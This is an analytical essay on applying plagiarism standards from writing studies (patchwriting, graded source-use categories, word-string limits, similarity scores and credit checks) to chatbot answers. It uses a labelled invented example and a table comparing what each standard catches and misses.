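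Sentence structure is also worth checking in a model's text. In *Using automated paraphrasing tools*, Leong (2025) quotes Davidson and Alcock, who told students in 1877 that a good paraphrase needs "an alteration of the structure of the sentences" as well as new words. To test how far software does this, Leong had QuillBot, Jasper and Microsoft's Copilot paraphrase 50 abstracts from the journal Nature, then counted how often each version used different ways of joining clauses. QuillBot's versions did not differ significantly from the originals on any count. Jasper and Copilot less often added information in clauses of equal weight, and more often used subordinate clauses to describe or restate.

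Such counts can miss a copied order of ideas. For example, "Supermarkets sell bread at a loss, and independent bakers cannot do so for long" has two clauses of equal weight. If a tool changes the second to "which independent bakers cannot do for long", the count changes but the ideas stay in the same order. Two texts can also have the same totals without matching sentence by sentence. Clause counts could help to select passages for checking, but a reader would still have to compare those passages with the source.

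The Citation Project's test of whether students work from whole sources can also be applied to models, but the result means something different. For students, a high share of citations to only one or two sentences cast doubt on whether they had understood their reading. An auditor could calculate the same share for a chatbot that answers from a supplied report. It would show whether readers were getting an account of the report or a few restated sentences from its opening, which matters to anyone who relies on the answer instead of reading the report. It wouldn't show whether the model had processed the whole report, because software can feed in every page.

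### What does not carry over

Howard's defence of patchwriting as part of learning has little evidence behind it even for students, and it doesn't fit a chatbot answering a customer. Developers do improve models through further training, but that requires finding and correcting faults, so it is no reason to overlook faults in answers that people are already using.

Students may also be a poor comparison because they write to be assessed, whereas a chatbot usually writes for somebody who wants information. A reporter or an office worker may be a closer match. That comparison doesn't necessarily mean a stricter standard, since Pecorari points out that reusing earlier text without attribution is common at work.

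Intent is harder to deal with. The Council of Writing Program Administrators defines plagiarism as deliberate, so it is unclear whether its definition covers models unless somebody decides whether a model can do anything deliberately. Brian Martin thinks it reasonable to say that only people can plagiarise, because a model has no purpose of its own. But he finds it more useful to compare the model to a speechwriter who plagiarises a speech that a politician then delivers. The politician misleads the audience without knowing it, and the original author gets no credit. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a politician can ask the speechwriter where a line came from and an honest speechwriter may remember, while a model may be unable to identify the source.

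A model often can't identify where its ideas came from. Lemley and Ouellette (2025), in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, accept that critics who call generative AI a "plagiarism machine" may be right, though not in the sense they intend. Lemley and Ouellette think it rarely copies an author's expression, but they call it "quite bad" at identifying the sources of its ideas. Jensen and Jensen (2025), in *AI literacy in the context of working with sources*, found that the accuracy of ChatGPT's references varied widely with the academic field and the way the user asked. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so their results are weak evidence of current error rates. Better reference-finding would help a model name a relevant work, but the model may not have learned the idea from that work.

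*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a researcher asks a chatbot to develop a half-formed argument and accepts the paragraph it returns. The paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by a scholar called Smith, which was in the model's training data. The researcher has never heard of Smith, so cannot cite her.

Earp and colleagues see two possible wrongs here. The researcher gets credit for somebody else's idea, and Smith loses the credit she deserves. Disclosing the use of AI, even with every prompt attached, deals with the first but not the second. Readers also lose out, because if they don't know the argument is Smith's, they can't find later papers that point out an error in it or repair that error.

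Earp and colleagues think how much blame the user deserves depends on how the source reached the model. The last column of the table is an inference about the graded categories, because they do not discuss those categories.

| How the model got the source | Responsibility, according to Earp and colleagues | Whether coders could grade the text |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplied it | The user was negligent in not checking it | Yes |
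| A search tool found it | The tool's design or the user's checking failed, and somebody could correct this | Yes, if the tool keeps a record of the pages it used |
| The model learned it in training | There may be nobody to blame | Only after somebody finds the source |

The last row is the most serious limit on applying these standards to models. The Citation Project's coders could grade a passage because the student had cited its source. Without the source, a close restatement of Smith looks like original prose, and refining the categories won't change that.

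Not everyone thinks the lost credit is a new problem. Stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025), a sceptical reply to Earp and colleagues, finds an underlying anxiety in the debate about chains of citation breaking down, and opens with quotations from Barthes and Foucault, who questioned the authority of the author long before chatbots. Earp and colleagues concede part of the point, since a colleague who read Smith decades ago and forgot her could pass on the idea in conversation without crediting her. They argue that AI differs because it could make such cases far more common, and because nobody can sensibly blame the program as they might the colleague.

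They also accept that a model might produce Smith's idea by coincidence, especially if her paper was one obscure item in its training data. Their claim that the user is not even negligent is less convincing, at least when the user is a researcher who never searched for earlier versions of the idea, because Resnik and Hosseini's argument about known risks applies there.

Earp and colleagues conclude that a choice between guilty and innocent may be inadequate for such cases. That supports using degrees, but their degrees measure how much a source influenced the text and how responsible the user is, while the writing-studies categories measure how closely the wording matches. A loose paraphrase could still depend entirely on one source.

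### Pecorari's doubt about shades of grey

Universities may reject a graded standard even if it is a good one. Pecorari (2023) made that case in *Generative AI*, a reply to an article by Warschauer and colleagues on AI and second-language writing. She thought their advice was sound but doubted that many universities would follow it, because AI resembled problems they had already understood and failed to solve.

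Pecorari first compared patchwriting with a case described by Warschauer and colleagues, in which a student was surprised to be criticised for using AI when richer classmates paid tutors to edit their work. She thought patchwriters were in the same position, because universities penalise them for reusing a published text but do not notice a tutor's contribution to a wealthier student's essay.

The second comparison was with proofreading. Warschauer and colleagues were confident that standards for acknowledging AI would emerge in time. Pecorari replied that people had used proofreaders since long before the internet. Yet in 2010, she noted, Harwood and colleagues found that the people they interviewed were still unsure what a proofreader could do and wanted explicit guidance. She suspected that the guidance was missing because institutions "like categorical rules" and are reluctant to admit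 that such questions are subjective and complex. She wrote that the systems that punish illegitimate writing "abhor shades of grey", although ordinary writing is messy.

She has since turned out to be partly wrong, because many of the policies Ansari coded now distinguish degrees of AI use, though not how closely a text may follow its source. *Writing in the AI era* (Hyland, 2026) still describes university policies that "draw firm boundaries around acceptable use", along with detection tools and an emphasis on the finished product.

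Pecorari's doubt is about universities, which have to run misconduct procedures. It applies less to a developer or an outside auditor who wants to describe what a model does and has no student to discipline.

### Binary rules for decisions, grades for audits

A binary rule has the advantage that writers can learn it in advance and officials have only one decision to make. Even a graded scale has to end in a yes-or-no decision, because a university either penalises a student or doesn't, and a filter either blocks a passage or lets it through. A graded scale that leaves the outcome to each assessor may be fairer in easy cases and less predictable in hard ones.

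Rules that only forbid "plagiarism" are not very predictable either. NSCC's *Paraphrasing vs Patchwriting*, a guide for students at a Canadian college, counts patchwriting as plagiarism even with a citation. Frye (2026), in *Aspirational Attribution*, a response to Lemley and Ouellette, says the essence of plagiarism is "always unattributed copying", which would excuse a cited patchwritten sentence. A writer who knows only that plagiarism is forbidden can't tell which view an assessor will take.

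A numerical limit solves that problem, but somebody has to choose the number. Mouser (2024), in *Writing with ChatGPT*, cites advice from Yale that copying more than two consecutive words without attribution counts as plagiarism, and asks whether copying two words would count too. He also describes a detection method that looks for unusual seven-word strings shared by two articles. Its designers chose some settings partly by intuition. Mouser also has a broader worry that treating plagiarism as simply present or absent teaches students to avoid an accusation instead of contributing something. He quotes Bouville, who compares this to teaching people to walk in order to avoid falling.

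A strict limit would also be nearly useless for a model's output if software searched the whole web. The GDELT Project's *Do LLM's Truly "Create" Or Merely "Arrange"* split a model's paragraph about peace lilies into the longest strings that also appeared on some web page. These strings included the five words "attention to their unique needs" and an 18-word sentence about watering. The short match is almost no evidence of copying. The long one is stronger evidence, but by itself it can't show whether the model learned the sentence from a web page or the page's owner got it from a chatbot.

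Grades are a better fit for auditing. Jamieson and Howard wanted people to use their 20% limit on shared language only in research, because it was arbitrary. An audit of a model resembles their study because it estimates how often something happens, and no individual's career depends on any one sentence. This extension to models is an inference that they did not propose.

The arithmetic is also encouraging. Suppose that 16% of the passages in which a chatbot credits a source are patchwritten, the same share as in the Citation Project. If an auditor grades 400 such passages at random, the 95% margin of error is

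1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 400) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between about 12% and 20%. With two coders per passage, that takes 800 judgements. The calculation assumes that the passages are independent and the coding is accurate. Occasional mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, but a consistent bias would not. Some of the Citation Project's coders excused patchwriting in papers from their own institutions, which is a reason not to let a developer's staff be the only people who grade its model.

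An audit can also lead to action without judging anybody guilty. A developer that found 16% patchwriting could retrain the model, change its instructions or make it quote more often, then measure again. It would still need a binary rule for blocking individual answers, and a string limit may be the only practical rule that is fast enough, but the audit could show whether that filter was turning copies into patchwriting.

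### One answer under three standards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why small towns lose their shops. A search tool fetches the article by Marsh, the invented author whose passage about bakeries appears at the start of this account. During training, the model also learned of Pell's finding that towns with a daily market kept their other shops. It writes this invented answer of 82 words:

> Marsh reports that small towns often lose their bakeries first. She explains that "independent bakers cannot match those prices for long" when supermarkets sell loaves below cost. She adds that when the baker shuts, nearby shops lose the early customers who kept them in business. Towns where people come in daily for fish or vegetables tend to keep the rest of their high street. A council with little money might therefore do more good by starting a market than by paying a baker's rent.

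The first standard forbids any run of five or more words from a source. The second sets a 30% threshold on a similarity score that counts runs of five or more words. Under the third, the assessor applies the graded categories and also checks whether each sentence credits its source. For now, we assume that the assessor has both articles and that the answer shares no run of five words with Pell's.

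| Sentence | Five-word limit | Words added to the similarity score | Category and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bakeries close first | Breaks it, with 7 words | 7 | Unmarked copying, credited: add quotation marks |
| 2. Bakers can't compete | Breaks it, with 8 words | 8 | Marked quotation, credited: acceptable |
| 3. Other shops suffer | Passes | 0 | Patchwriting, credited: rewrite or quote |
| 4. Daily visitors help | Passes | 0 | Paraphrase, uncredited: name Pell |
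| 5. Start a market | Passes | 0 | Synthesis: acceptable once the answer names Pell |
| Whole answer | Fails | 15 of 82 words, or 18%: passes | Three repairs needed |

The answer fails the string limit partly because of its one correct quotation. If the software ignores text in quotation marks, only the first sentence fails, and the similarity score falls to 9%. With or without the quotation, neither measure detects the copying in the third sentence, which follows Marsh's clauses in order ("Once the bakery closes, neighbouring shops lose the morning trade...") but replaces nearly every content word. Neither detects what the answer takes from Pell.

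Assessors using a binary plagiarism rule might judge the whole answer to be plagiarism for different reasons. The third sentence is plagiarism under the Canadian college's guide, while the fourth is the clearest case under Frye's definition. A developer told only that the answer was plagiarism wouldn't know whether to work on the model's paraphrasing or its citations.

The last sentence belongs in a synthesis because neither Marsh nor Pell recommends a market over a subsidy. Hyland suggests treating originality as a contribution, such as advancing an argument or offering an interpretation, so that new wording matters less. None of the counts can measure such a contribution. An assessor would also have to decide whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, which is a question about quality. Lemley and Ouellette similarly want copyright infringement, plagiarism and poor scholarly practice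 treated separately, since each does a different kind of harm.

More realistically, suppose the assessor has only the supplied source, Marsh's article. The fourth sentence then looks like the model's own observation, and the fifth looks more original than it is, so an assessor applying the graded standard finds two faults instead of three. Earp and colleagues suggest that users run AI text through plagiarism software and academic search tools before publishing it. Text-matching software would not find Pell's article, because the answer shares no long run of words with it. A search by meaning might find it, but somebody would then have to judge whether the ideas match closely enough to require credit.

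A similarity score alone doesn't show why a text matches its sources, whether a student or a model wrote it. Hassanipour and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT paraphrase three texts with five different prompts and reported an average "plagiarism rate" of 45%. Without the matching passages, a reader can't tell whether the rate reflects patchwriting, technical terms that have no substitute, or both.

The final table separates credit from the graded categories because the Citation Project graded only passages that named a source. The entries draw on the studies of students, models and software, and the comparison is a judgement based on those studies.

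| Standard | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary plagiarism rule | Whole texts or long passages taken without credit, once somebody suspects them | The difference between a missing quotation mark and a stolen article | Little to state, but assessors reach different verdicts and a wrong one can harm a person |
| Word-string limit | Exact copying above the chosen length, even while a model is writing | Patchwriting with short matches, borrowed plots and methods, missing credit | Very little per answer, but it flags correct quotations and stock phrases and can encourage word-swapping |
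| Similarity score | A large total amount of matching text, with a list of possible sources | A short copied passage in a long text, patchwriting by synonym, missing credit | A subscription, and a person's time to read the highlighted passages |
| Graded categories | Missing quotation marks, patchwriting and a shortage of summary | Sources that the coders don't have, and wrong meanings unless coders check for them | Two trained readers for each text, with the source beside them |
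| Separate check on credit | Uncredited wording, ideas and methods | Close wording that has a citation, and sources that nobody finds | A few minutes for a supplied source, but possibly hours of an expert's time for one in the training text |
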